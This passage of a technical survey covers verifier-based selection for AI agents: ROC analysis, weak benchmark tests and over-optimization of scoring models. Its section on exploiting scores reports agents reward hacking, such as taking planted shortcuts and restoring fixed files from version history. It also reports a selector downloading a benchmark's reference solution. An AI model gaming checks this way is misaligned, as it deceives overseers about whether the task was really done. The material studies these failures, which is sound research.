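Many verifiers give a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the system accepts a candidate. Each threshold has its own t and f. A *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots t against f for every threshold. Both are 0 when the threshold is so high that the verifier accepts nothing, and both are 1 when it is so low that the verifier accepts everything. A useful verifier's curve rises steeply at first, because the highest scores go mostly to correct candidates.

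Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the accuracy of selection on a given question depends only on p and this curve. Two verifiers with the same curve give the same accuracy, even if one is a test suite and the other a language model. When the system delivers the first accepted candidate, accuracy is the formula given earlier, and the average number of tries is

1 / (pt + (1 − p)f).

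The table shows three thresholds on an invented curve, with p = 0.3.

| Threshold | t | f | Accepted candidates that are correct | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1.00 | 0.30 | 59% | 2.0 |
| Medium | 0.95 | 0.05 | 89% | 3.1 |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.01 | 96% | 5.3 |

More computation can raise accuracy, but only if the developer uses it to apply a stricter threshold. The gain usually has a limit, set by the ratio t/f at the strictest thresholds. If the invented curve is a straight line between its strict point and the origin, the ratio stays at 60, so any stricter threshold needs more tries but still gives 96% accuracy. Accuracy can reach 100% only if the ratio grows without limit, for example when some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one.

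A strict filter can also reject many correct candidates. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, 47.8% of the patches accepted by a filter based on generated tests were correct, but the filter kept only a fifth of all the correct patches.

#### First accepted candidate or best of n

Best-of-n has no threshold, but its accuracy follows from the same curve. Write t(f) for the height of the curve at f. Then

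accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫ ψ(f)^(n − 1) df, where ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t(f)),

and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The part after "1 −" is the probability that a wrong candidate wins. Any of the n candidates could be that winner, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. Suppose that a share f of all wrong candidates would score higher than this one. Then ψ(f) is the probability that another candidate, right or wrong, scores lower. All n − 1 others must do so, which gives the power, and the integral averages over f. For a perfect verifier, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is pass@n.

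Dorner and colleagues prove that delivering the first accepted candidate is at least as accurate as best-of-n if the threshold is set so that the average number of tries equals n and the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the threshold loosens.

For example, suppose p = 0.3 and the verifier scores every correct candidate above every wrong one. Best-of-2 succeeds 51% of the time. Now suppose the agent instead samples until a candidate passes a threshold that accepts all correct candidates and the top two-sevenths of the wrong ones. Half of all candidates pass, so this method also takes two tries on average, but it succeeds 60% of the time. It does better because it stops after one try when the first score is high and uses the saved tries when early candidates score badly.

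The advantage shrinks as the budget grows, and in the limit both methods reach the same accuracy. Best-of-n also has practical benefits, because the developer knows the number of runs in advance and can do them all at once. The other method makes its attempts one at a time and needs a well-chosen threshold.

#### Why small experiments do not predict large ones

Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy with a few candidates is an unreliable guide to accuracy with many, for example when a developer extends a trend from two, four and eight candidates to a hundred. Small and large budgets depend on different parts of the curve. Most of the gain from the first few candidates comes from rejecting obviously bad ones, while the result with many depends on whether the highest-scoring candidates are correct.

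If two verifiers can each reject the worst half of the wrong candidates without losing any correct ones, then with p = 0.3 both raise accuracy to 46% at an average of about 1.5 tries. Measurements up to that point can't distinguish them, even if one ranks the remaining candidates perfectly and the other ranks them at random. Stricter thresholds would then raise the first verifier's accuracy to 100% but leave the second's at 46%.

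In general, a developer can't predict best-of-n accuracy at large n from results at smaller n. If a verifier's accuracy levels off below 100%, then for any chosen n there are other possible verifiers that give almost the same results up to that point, but some eventually fall to 0 accuracy and others rise to 100%. Knowing that the curve is concave rules out a fall, but the developer still can't tell whether accuracy is about to level off or keep improving.

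Experiments with Qwen and Llama models on mathematics questions agreed with the theory. For individual questions, Dorner and colleagues estimated the curve from 1,000 scored answers and closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. Across a whole set of school mathematics problems, a verifier with 4 billion parameters and one with 32 billion performed equally well at small budgets and differed only at larger ones. These experiments tested single answers to short questions. For long agent runs, collecting enough scored candidates to estimate the strict end of the curve would be expensive.

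### Benchmark tests accept wrong patches too

The hidden tests that score a benchmark also accept some wrong solutions. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in SWE-bench by having GPT-4o write extra tests for each issue. They ran the new tests on the developers' reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers judged whether the original tests had missed something. One issue required a curve-fitting function to handle missing values. The original tests used only data with missing values in both coordinates, so they accepted a patch that fails when only one coordinate has them.

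UTBoost found gaps in the tests for 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 patches that had passed on those issues, 92 (16%) were wrong. On SWE-bench Lite, it found gaps for 23 issues, where 170 of 599 passing patches (28%) were wrong. The researchers also repaired the program that reads the test logs, because it had sometimes mistaken a line of description for a test name. Across both benchmarks, correcting the tests and the log-reading program exposed 345 patches that SWE-bench had wrongly counted as successes.

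More recent audits have found many more errors. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write tests for parts of the changed code that the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. In one issue, the code had to put a database password into an environment variable, which accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so it passed 25 agents' patches that would fail on a numeric one. With the stronger tests, the top agent's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

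Ma and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.8's patches in a similar way, using a model to search for a test that the reference patch passes and Claude's patch fails. The audit reduced the share of issues counted as solved from 85.0% to 58.2%. Wu and colleagues also discuss PatchDiff, an earlier audit that ran all of each project's available tests instead of only the benchmark's selection.

| Audit of SWE-bench Verified | Passing patches checked | Rejected | Share |
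|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff, all developer tests | 877 | 68 | 7.8% |
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 | 105 | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 doubtful issues | 11,041 | 1,683 | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS, all issues | 11,041 | 2,184 | 19.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | 425 | 134 | 31.5% |

The higher figures may include some correct patches, because a test based on the reference patch can reject a different but valid solution. SWE-ABS found this problem in its own new tests for 53 issues and corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Such cases are hard to settle. PatchDiff also compared patches directly with the reference and flagged 260 of the 877 as behaving differently. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

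Maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches that agents wrote from mid-2024 to late 2025, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. The rejection rate isn't an estimate of how many patches were wrong, because maintainers can reject working code for reasons such as style, and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback.

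Harder benchmarks have the same weakness. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation after an audit. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to reviewers assisted by AI agents, and in 9.4% according to human engineers. Many of the other faults make scores too low. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a revised version of the benchmark that changed 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests required details that the task never mentioned.

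Weak benchmark tests inflate coverage more than they inflate pass@1. Suppose an agent can never solve a certain issue, but the benchmark accepts 5% of its wrong patches. The issue then adds 0.05 of a task to expected pass@1 and 0.92 of a task to expected pass@50. Some of the rise in published coverage curves may therefore come from wrong patches that the tests accepted.

Gaps in a benchmark's tests can make selection look better or worse than it is. If a selector's tests have the same gaps, it will choose some wrong patches and the benchmark will count them as successes. Stroebl and colleagues point out that their false positives would have gone undetected if they had used the original tests both to select programs and to score them. A more careful selector can lose credit, as with the eigenvalue program in Terminal-Bench. UTBoost and SWE-ABS rescored the patches agents had submitted to the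 leaderboard, but to find out how much of a reported gain from selection is real, researchers would have to apply the stronger tests to the whole pool of candidates, including those the selector passed over.

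## What happens when the highest score is not the best work

Pass/fail tests do harm when they accept a wrong candidate. Verifiers that give scores cause a further problem when the system delivers the highest-scoring candidate, because even if the scores are right on average, the highest of many is probably too high.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose the quality of an agent's runs on a task is normally distributed, with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. A judge's score is the true quality plus a random error, also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The run with the highest score is usually both better than average and overrated by the judge.

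| Runs | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Chance that the judge overrated the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 64.6 | 57.3 | 80% |
| 16 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 94% |
| 64 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 98% |

In this example, the chance in the last column is exactly n/(n + 1). Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value and overpaid.

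Selection still helps here, because true quality rises along with the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of the winner's lead is real:

expected quality = average + (score − average) · V_q / (V_q + V_e),

where V_q is the variance of true quality and V_e the variance of the judge's error. In the example, half of the lead is real. If the judge's error had a standard deviation of 20, only a fifth would be.

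Random errors of this kind reduce the gain from selection but never turn it into a loss. Quality falls as n grows only if the candidates with the highest scores are worse than those scoring just below them.

### How far best-of-n moves from the generator

A common measure of how much selection changes a generator's behaviour is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each output that best-of-n delivers, it takes the logarithm of how many times more probable that output has become than in a single run. It then averages these logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

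KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms. Earlier papers had treated this as an equation. The bound is 3.2 for 64 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, so each doubling of n adds less than 0.7.

The bound is close to the true value when each possible output is improbable, as with long agent runs, which almost never repeat exactly. It can be far too high when there are few possible outputs. If a generator gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n is.

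Best-of-n therefore stays fairly close to what the generator already does. It can deliver only what the generator produced, and it can't make any output more than n times as probable as before. But this bound doesn't guarantee quality. At n = 64, a fault that appears in 1% of runs can appear in nearly half of the delivered outputs without exceeding that bound.

For this reason, Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that distance alone doesn't show how vulnerable a method is. A judge that adds ten points to every run's correct score is always wrong, but it selects the same run as a perfect judge. A small change in behaviour can do more harm than a large one if it favours a fault that was already common.

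### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as selection becomes stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated a large scoring model's ratings as the "true" quality. They trained smaller scoring models on the large model's labels of which answer in each pair was better. They then selected answers with a small model and rated the winners with the large one.

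The small model's score kept rising with n, while true quality rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in true quality over a single answer followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(KL divergence).

The formula's constants, α and β, depend on the scoring model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. They calculated the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n.

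The gain is highest at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 candidates. At 60,000 candidates the gain is still two-thirds of its peak, because the divergence grows slowly with n. An experiment with a few dozen candidates would show the gain rising but not the later decline.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the scoring model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the model may keep giving them higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. Larger scoring models had a smaller β, so selection could be stronger before quality fell. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

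These experiments used GPT-3 models and single answers, so their numbers don't carry over to today's agents. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design with newer models and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied M, the number of labelled comparisons used to train the scoring model, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true quality that best-of-n reached grew roughly with √(log M). If the growth were exactly proportional, raising M from 600 to 300,000 would increase the best possible gain by only about 40%. For the smallest scoring model, however, a formula based on log M fitted almost equally well.

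The trained scorers of Cobbe and colleagues and of Shum and colleagues, described earlier, could also choose worse as the pool grew.

### Honest overestimates and reward hacking

An honest overestimate is a high score for a run that attempted the task and fell short. In reward hacking, the run gets a high score without doing the task, for example by editing the tests. Some papers, including the one by Khalaf and colleagues, use "reward hacking" for any drop in true quality as selection gets stronger, a definition that covers both cases.

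Averaging several judgements reduces random overestimates, but it doesn't help when an agent has changed the tests, because the rewritten tests pass every time.

If a fraction h of the runs on a task exploits the verifier, a pool of n independent runs contains at least one exploit with probability

1 − (1 − h)^n.

For h = 1% and n = 64, this is 47%. The next table adds such exploits to the earlier example, on the assumption that an exploit always gets the highest score and is worth nothing.

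| Runs | Chance that the pool contains an exploit | Winner's true quality without exploits | Winner's true quality with 1% exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 57.3 | 55.0 |
| 16 | 15% | 62.5 | 53.2 |
| 64 | 47% | 66.6 | 35.0 |

Picking the highest-scoring of four runs gives better work than a single run, but picking from 64 gives much worse work, even though the winner's score is higher. Rare exploits are enough to cause this rise and fall in quality.

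Real cases can be milder. A judge may recognise an exploit and give it a low score. Exploits may also be concentrated on a few tasks, in which case extra runs do less damage, as with wrong acceptances.

### How often agents exploit a score

The base rate h depends heavily on the task. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) contains three machine-learning tasks in which an agent repeatedly improves a prediction program and checks it on a public test set. Each task has a planted shortcut that raises the public score but fails on a hidden test set. In one task, the same users or devices appear in the training data and the public test set, so a program can look up their past values instead of learning to predict new ones. The lookup fails on the hidden set, which contains only new users and devices.

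Judging models classified 57.1% of the runs by seven agents as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it logged experiments, the rate was 46.8%. The prompt warned against reward hacking in half of all runs, but the warning lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

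Prasad and colleagues planted the shortcuts on purpose, so these figures don't estimate h for ordinary work. Without the warning, the prompt asked only for a better score, so some of the shortcuts were arguably a fair reading of it. The results are most relevant where an agent can see its score and easily inflate it. If 57% of runs on a task take the shortcut, a pool of three contains at least one such run 92% of the time, and choosing by public score would probably select it.

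An audit of command-line work found a far lower rate of reward hacking. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied turn-level selection, where a second model chooses each action from four or eight proposals. A judging agent examined all 2,300 passing runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and labelled 17 as reward hacking. It had access to the task files, the reference solution and the full record of each run.

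The rate was 0.9% without selection (4 of 430 passes) and 0.7% with it (13 of 1,870). It did not grow with the number of proposals. There were 9 cases with four proposals and 4 cases with eight, out of nearly equal numbers of passes. The audit found too few cases to rule out a modest increase or decrease.

In three of the 17 cases, the agent was supposed to repair a security flaw but instead restored the corrected file from the project's version history. In another case, where the task was ambiguous, the selector itself chose a proposal to look in the benchmark's public repository, on the grounds that the code there probably defined the expected answer. It then kept choosing actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution.

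### Overestimated actions in robot control

Best-of-n selection gave less reassuring results with simulated robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence.

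The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator, either by putting noise in the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They then rescored the chosen movements with an accurate simulator. When the robot had to place a frying pan, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the score from the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

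More candidates also led to more unsafe choices that the verifier had predicted to be safe. On one set of saved decisions, a rule that rejected every action predicted to be unsafe still chose 95 unsafe actions when choosing among 5 candidates and 161 when choosing among 75. The count left out decisions where no candidate was predicted to be safe. These are rarer with more candidates, so part of the rise may come from counting more decisions.

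In one group of tasks about safety around people, the verifier's simulator made the arm respond too strongly, and the share of tasks completed safely fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose this group because it showed the effect clearly. Across all 60 tasks and the three types of error, selecting from 75 candidates still helped slightly. Safe completion rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0%, and episodes with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. A perfect verifier would have raised safe completion to 49.8% and reduced episodes with a violation to 4.5%.

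### Why the results differ

| | BAITBENCH | Turn-level selection | Robot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Single runs, no selection | 4 or 8 per turn | Up to 75 per decision |
| Source of error | Planted shortcuts in the data | Whatever the tasks and models produced | Errors added to the verifier |
| Failure counted | Runs that used a shortcut | Passing runs that used a shortcut | Unsafe actions that looked safe |
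| Result | 57.1% of runs | 0.7% of passes, no growth with n | More of them with larger n |

The audit and the robot study measured different failures. The robot's overrated movements were estimation errors, not the result of the robot-control model gaming the simulator. Bhandari and colleagues looked only for shortcuts in runs that passed, so their audit did not count cases where the selector overrated an ordinary action and the run failed as a result.

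Selection was also weaker in the terminal experiments, because extreme errors have far fewer chances to occur among eight proposals than among 75. The selectors were more capable than the agents whose actions they judged, compared the proposals directly instead of taking the highest numerical score, and chose without seeing the hidden test results. A terminal agent can often correct a bad action after reading the output, but a robot that touches a person's hand has already broken the safety rule.

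The audit's low rate therefore may not hold when best-of-n selects among dozens of finished runs by a test score that the agent can see. BAITBENCH is closer to that situation, but it measured how often agents take shortcuts and did not select among their runs.

### Remedies and their measured effect

#### Soft selection

Soft selection draws a candidate at random, with higher scores more likely to win:

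probability of candidate i = exp(λs_i) / Σ_j exp(λs_j),

where s_i is the candidate's score. With λ = 0, every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-n. For two candidates with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, λ = 10 gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. A single overrated candidate then no longer decides the outcome, but the system also makes less use of accurate scores.

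Khattar and colleagues tested this with 75 candidates. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gain was similar when the arm responded too strongly, but with noisy object positions safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. These results are for the best of four settings, picked using the same tasks, so the gains on new tasks would probably be smaller.

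They also adjusted the weights of safety and progress in the score, following *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which combines several scores in a weighted sum. On the tasks about safety around people, the new weights raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across 57 tasks left out of the fitting, they made little difference for the arm that responded too strongly and worsened results for the one that responded too weakly.

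#### Pessimistic scoring

A pessimistic score subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the scoring model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts badly for unusual answers, so its error shows how unfamiliar an answer is. The system selects the answer with the highest value of

score − λ · prediction error.

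The table gives accuracy at the best number of candidates and at 512, for a small Llama model on three sets of reasoning questions.

| Selection by | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

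The penalty prevented most of the decline on school mathematics and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. On the two harder sets, ignoring the score and choosing the most typical answer worked best, so using the scoring model made the results worse there. Like voting, choosing typical answers fails when most runs use the same shortcut, as in BAITBENCH, because the shortcut is then typical and the penalty won't remove it.

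#### Regularised selection

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove an upper limit on how much worse best-of-n can do than ideal selection. The limit has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows in proportion to ε√n, where ε is the root-mean-square error of the scores on the generator's own answers. The number of candidates that minimises the limit is proportional to ε^(−2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, so it quadruples when the verifier's error falls to one-eighth.

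Their alternative gives each candidate the weight

max(0, (score − c) / b),

where b sets how cautious the selection is, and the software chooses c so that the weights average 1. It then accepts candidates at random with probability proportional to their weight. In the ideal version, no answer can become more probable than before by a factor greater than the largest weight, however many candidates the system generates. If that weight is 10, an exploit in 1% of runs can make up at most 10% of deliveries.

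With 8,192 candidates and the weakest of four scoring models, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than a single answer on school mathematics, while the regularised method was 0.9% more accurate. With the two strongest scoring models, both methods improved accuracy by 12–13%, so a better scoring model helped far more than a more cautious selection rule. Huang and colleagues report that many of the differences in their experiments were not statistically significant, even though they chose the best value of b for their method. Yu and colleagues criticise the regularised method as too conservative because it makes good but unusual answers less likely to be chosen.

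#### A fresh verifier for the final choice

These three methods depend on the original verifier's scores. In the robot study, rejecting actions that the verifier predicted to be unsafe could not remove the ones it wrongly predicted to be safe. Catching those errors requires new evidence, such as a second simulator or a test not used in the selection.

A fresh verifier can correct the estimate of the winner's quality. In the example at the start, an independent judge with equally large errors would score the winner of 64 runs at 66.6 on average, which is its true average quality, instead of 83.1. BAITBENCH's hidden test sets provide the same correction. On the two tasks scored by prediction error, the typical error of runs classified as reward hacking was about 1.0 higher on the hidden set than on the public one, compared with 0.01 for the other runs.

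Wahi describes a similar case from a system in use. A change to the system's instructions raised a judge's approval rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly because the system copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of reported defects that were real did not change.

A second verifier can also make the choice, for example from the eight runs that the first verifier scored highest. R2E-Gym combines a judge and tests in much this way and solved more issues than with either alone, though the gain may come partly from the two examining different things. The second verifier helps less if it shares the first one's mistakes. It also becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use its scores to choose prompts, models or values of n, because they will then tend to keep the versions that it overrates.

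## Selecting during the run and sharing results between agents

Selecting among finished runs can't improve them, however good the verifier is. If an agent installs the wrong version of a package on its fifth turn and never recovers, selection can only discard that run, along with any good work in it. Selection also can't combine runs. If one agent finds the cause of a bug but writes a poor fix, and another could easily have fixed the bug but never finds the cause, both runs fail.

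The damage from early mistakes grows with the length of the task. Suppose each turn has a 2% chance of a mistake that ruins the run. The table compares choosing perfectly among four finished runs with doing a single run in which that chance is 1%.

| Turns needed | One run | Perfect choice among four runs | One run, half the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45% | 91% | 67% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 7% | 13% |

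Extra runs help more than preventing mistakes on the short task. On the long task, nearly every run contains a fatal mistake, so preventing mistakes helps about twice as much as choosing among finished runs.

### Tree search

Tree search lets an agent go back to a point before a mistake. The start of the task is the root of the tree, and each action leads from one state to a new one. The search repeats four steps:

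1. The system picks a promising state that it has already reached.
2. The model proposes several actions from that state. The system carries out each one, restoring the state before the next.
3. A judging model estimates how likely each new state is to lead to success.
4. The system uses these estimates to update the scores of the earlier states on the same branch. It then returns to step 1, which may take it back to a much earlier state.

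Zhou and colleagues applied this to language-model agents in 2023 with LATS (Language Agent Tree Search). LATS uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, which picks the next state by the highest value of

V(s) + w · √(ln N(parent) / N(s)).

V(s) is the average score of the branch so far, N is the number of visits, and w sets how much the search favours rarely tried branches. Suppose the search has visited one branch eight times with an average score of 0.6, and another twice with an average of 0.5. With w = 1, the formula gives 1.14 for the first and 1.57 for the second, so the search tries the second branch next. When an attempt fails, the model also writes a short reflection on why, which it can read in later attempts.

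Koh and colleagues (2024) used a simpler search for web tasks, always continuing from the page with the best score. It raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on VisualWebArena, which tests web tasks that involve images, by a relative 40% or so, to 26.4%. SWE-Search (Antoniades et al., 2024) applied Monte Carlo tree search to repository issues and reported an average relative gain of 23% across five models. Today's agents score far higher than the agents in these studies without any search.

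Step 2 is the weak point because the system has to restore earlier states exactly. Version control makes this fairly easy for source files. Restoring a whole machine is harder, since it may have running programs, open connections and a changed database. Koh and colleagues returned to earlier states by reloading the website and repeating the earlier clicks. This is slow, and it fails if the site has since changed. No method can undo a sent email or a completed purchase.

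### One-step lookahead

Zainullina and colleagues avoided the problem in 2025 by comparing actions before carrying any of them out. Their agent proposes several actions, and a trained model called a critic estimates Q(s, a), the probability that the run will eventually succeed if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. The agent carries out only the action with the highest estimate, so it never needs to return to an earlier state. Combined with selection among finished runs, this method doubled the success rate of a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, to 40.8%.

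Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success from its current state, and four proposed actions would give it chances of 40%, 45%, 50% and 65%. A good critic picks the last. An action's *advantage* is its success probability minus the state's average, which is 15 points here. Bhandari and colleagues prove that using a critic to select actions does not lower the expected result if the chosen actions have an average advantage of at least zero. This average is taken over the states the agent reaches when it uses the critic, so the critic can be wrong in some states if it makes up for this in others.

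Lookahead uses less information than tree search, because a critic has to predict an action's result from the text of the command, while tree search evaluates the actual result.

### Turn-level selection with an untrained selector

Bhandari and colleagues replaced the trained critic with an ordinary language model, which acts as the selector. At each turn, the generator proposes N actions independently. The selector reads the task, the record of the run so far and all N proposals, but not the generator's private reasoning, and picks one action. It is instructed to favour concrete actions with checkable results, and to avoid repeating what has already failed or submitting too early. The system carries out the chosen action, adds the output to the record and discards the other proposals.

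This needs only one copy of the environment, so it could work for an agent on a user's own computer, where nobody can set up four identical machines and keep the best one.

The generators were K2-Horizon, with 375 billion parameters, and Qwen3.6, with 35 billion. The selectors were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each combination attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 four times. The table shows the share of runs that ended in each way, averaged over the two selectors.

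| Generator | Proposals per turn | Solved | Wrong submission | Context full | Out of time | Agent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 20.2% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 19.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 20.9% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 44.9% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 38.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
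| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

Two proposals per turn gave about the same results as one. K2-Horizon did slightly worse with eight proposals than with four, but the difference is only eight or nine runs out of 712 and may be noise. More runs also timed out, because generating and choosing among extra proposals takes time and every run had the same eight-hour limit.

Selection helped the two generators in different ways. Almost all of K2-Horizon's gain came from runs that would otherwise have filled the context window (the amount of text the model can read at once) or ended in an error, while its share of wrong submissions hardly changed. Qwen3.6 gained because it submitted fewer wrong results.

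#### Shorter and more consistent runs

Runs that selected among four proposals took about 40% fewer turns, and runs that selected among eight took about 50% fewer. Compared with a random choice among the same proposals, the selectors more often picked actions that edited a file or ran a test, and less often picked actions that only read something. They also tended to pick long commands that chain several steps, so part of the drop in turns comes from doing more in each turn.

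The agents were also more consistent with selection, solving more tasks in at least two, at least three, and all four of their four attempts. Best-of-n can make the delivered results more consistent, but the individual runs still vary as much as before.

A judging model, also a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, looked for 28 kinds of bad behaviour in 360 runs on 36 tasks. It found agents stuck in a loop in 42% of Qwen3.6's runs without selection and about 25% with it. The share of runs in which agents retried a failed action without diagnosing the failure fell from 44% to 22%. K2-Horizon also improved on both measures, but its comparison is biased in favour of selection because Bhandari and colleagues chose the 36 tasks for having been failed by K2-Horizon at least once without a selector. Its ordinary runs therefore look worse than they would on a fresh set of tasks. The selectors had also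 been told to avoid repeating failures, so a decline in looping mainly shows that they followed their instructions.

#### Token counts

| Generator | Selector | Proposals per turn | Turns | Generator tokens | Selector tokens | Total, relative to one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | None | 1 | 69.5 | 72,000 | – | 1.0 |
| K2-Horizon | Kimi-K3 | 4 | 41.0 | 196,000 | 67,000 | 3.6 |
| K2-Horizon | Kimi-K3 | 8 | 33.9 | 334,000 | 69,000 | 5.6 |
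| K2-Horizon | DeepSeek | 4 | 41.2 | 197,000 | 85,000 | 3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | DeepSeek | 8 | 36.8 | 346,000 | 107,000 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | None | 1 | 64.9 | 50,000 | – | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | Kimi-K3 | 4 | 40.5 | 171,000 | 89,000 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.6 | Kimi-K3 | 8 | 34.0 | 310,000 | 98,000 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek | 4 | 40.4 | 174,000 | 112,000 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek | 8 | 34.3 | 307,000 | 125,000 | 8.7 |

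With four proposals per turn, the generator, K2-Horizon, wrote only 2.7 times as much, rather than four times, because the runs became shorter. Including the selector's output, the total was between 3.6 and 3.9 times as much. These figures exclude the tokens that the models read, and the selector also has to read the record of the run at every turn.

#### Why not give the task to the selector?

Both selectors are better at these tasks than the agents they guided. In public evaluations with a different harness, Kimi-K3 alone solves about 88% of Terminal-Bench. Bhandari and colleagues give two figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 82% and 90%, both higher than the 77.9% that K2-Horizon reached with help. Anyone who can use Kimi-K3 as a selector could probably get better results by giving it the whole task.

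Selecting may not use fewer tokens, either. With Qwen3.6, the selectors wrote 89,000 to 125,000 tokens per run, while an ordinary Qwen3.6 run takes 50,000 in total. Bhandari and colleagues consider the experiment closer to a thought experiment than a practical method. It shows that the weaker models often proposed better actions than the ones they would have taken, but it leaves open whether picking out those actions requires a stronger model.

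### Letting a model select its own actions

In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same idea and included *self-selection*, where one model both proposes the actions and chooses among them. Their main generator was TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work. It proposed eight actions per turn on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks.

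| Selector | Method | Solved in a single run |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B | All eight proposals in one prompt | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B | Comparison in pairs | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B, trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | Comparison in pairs | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All eight proposals in one prompt | 68.0% |

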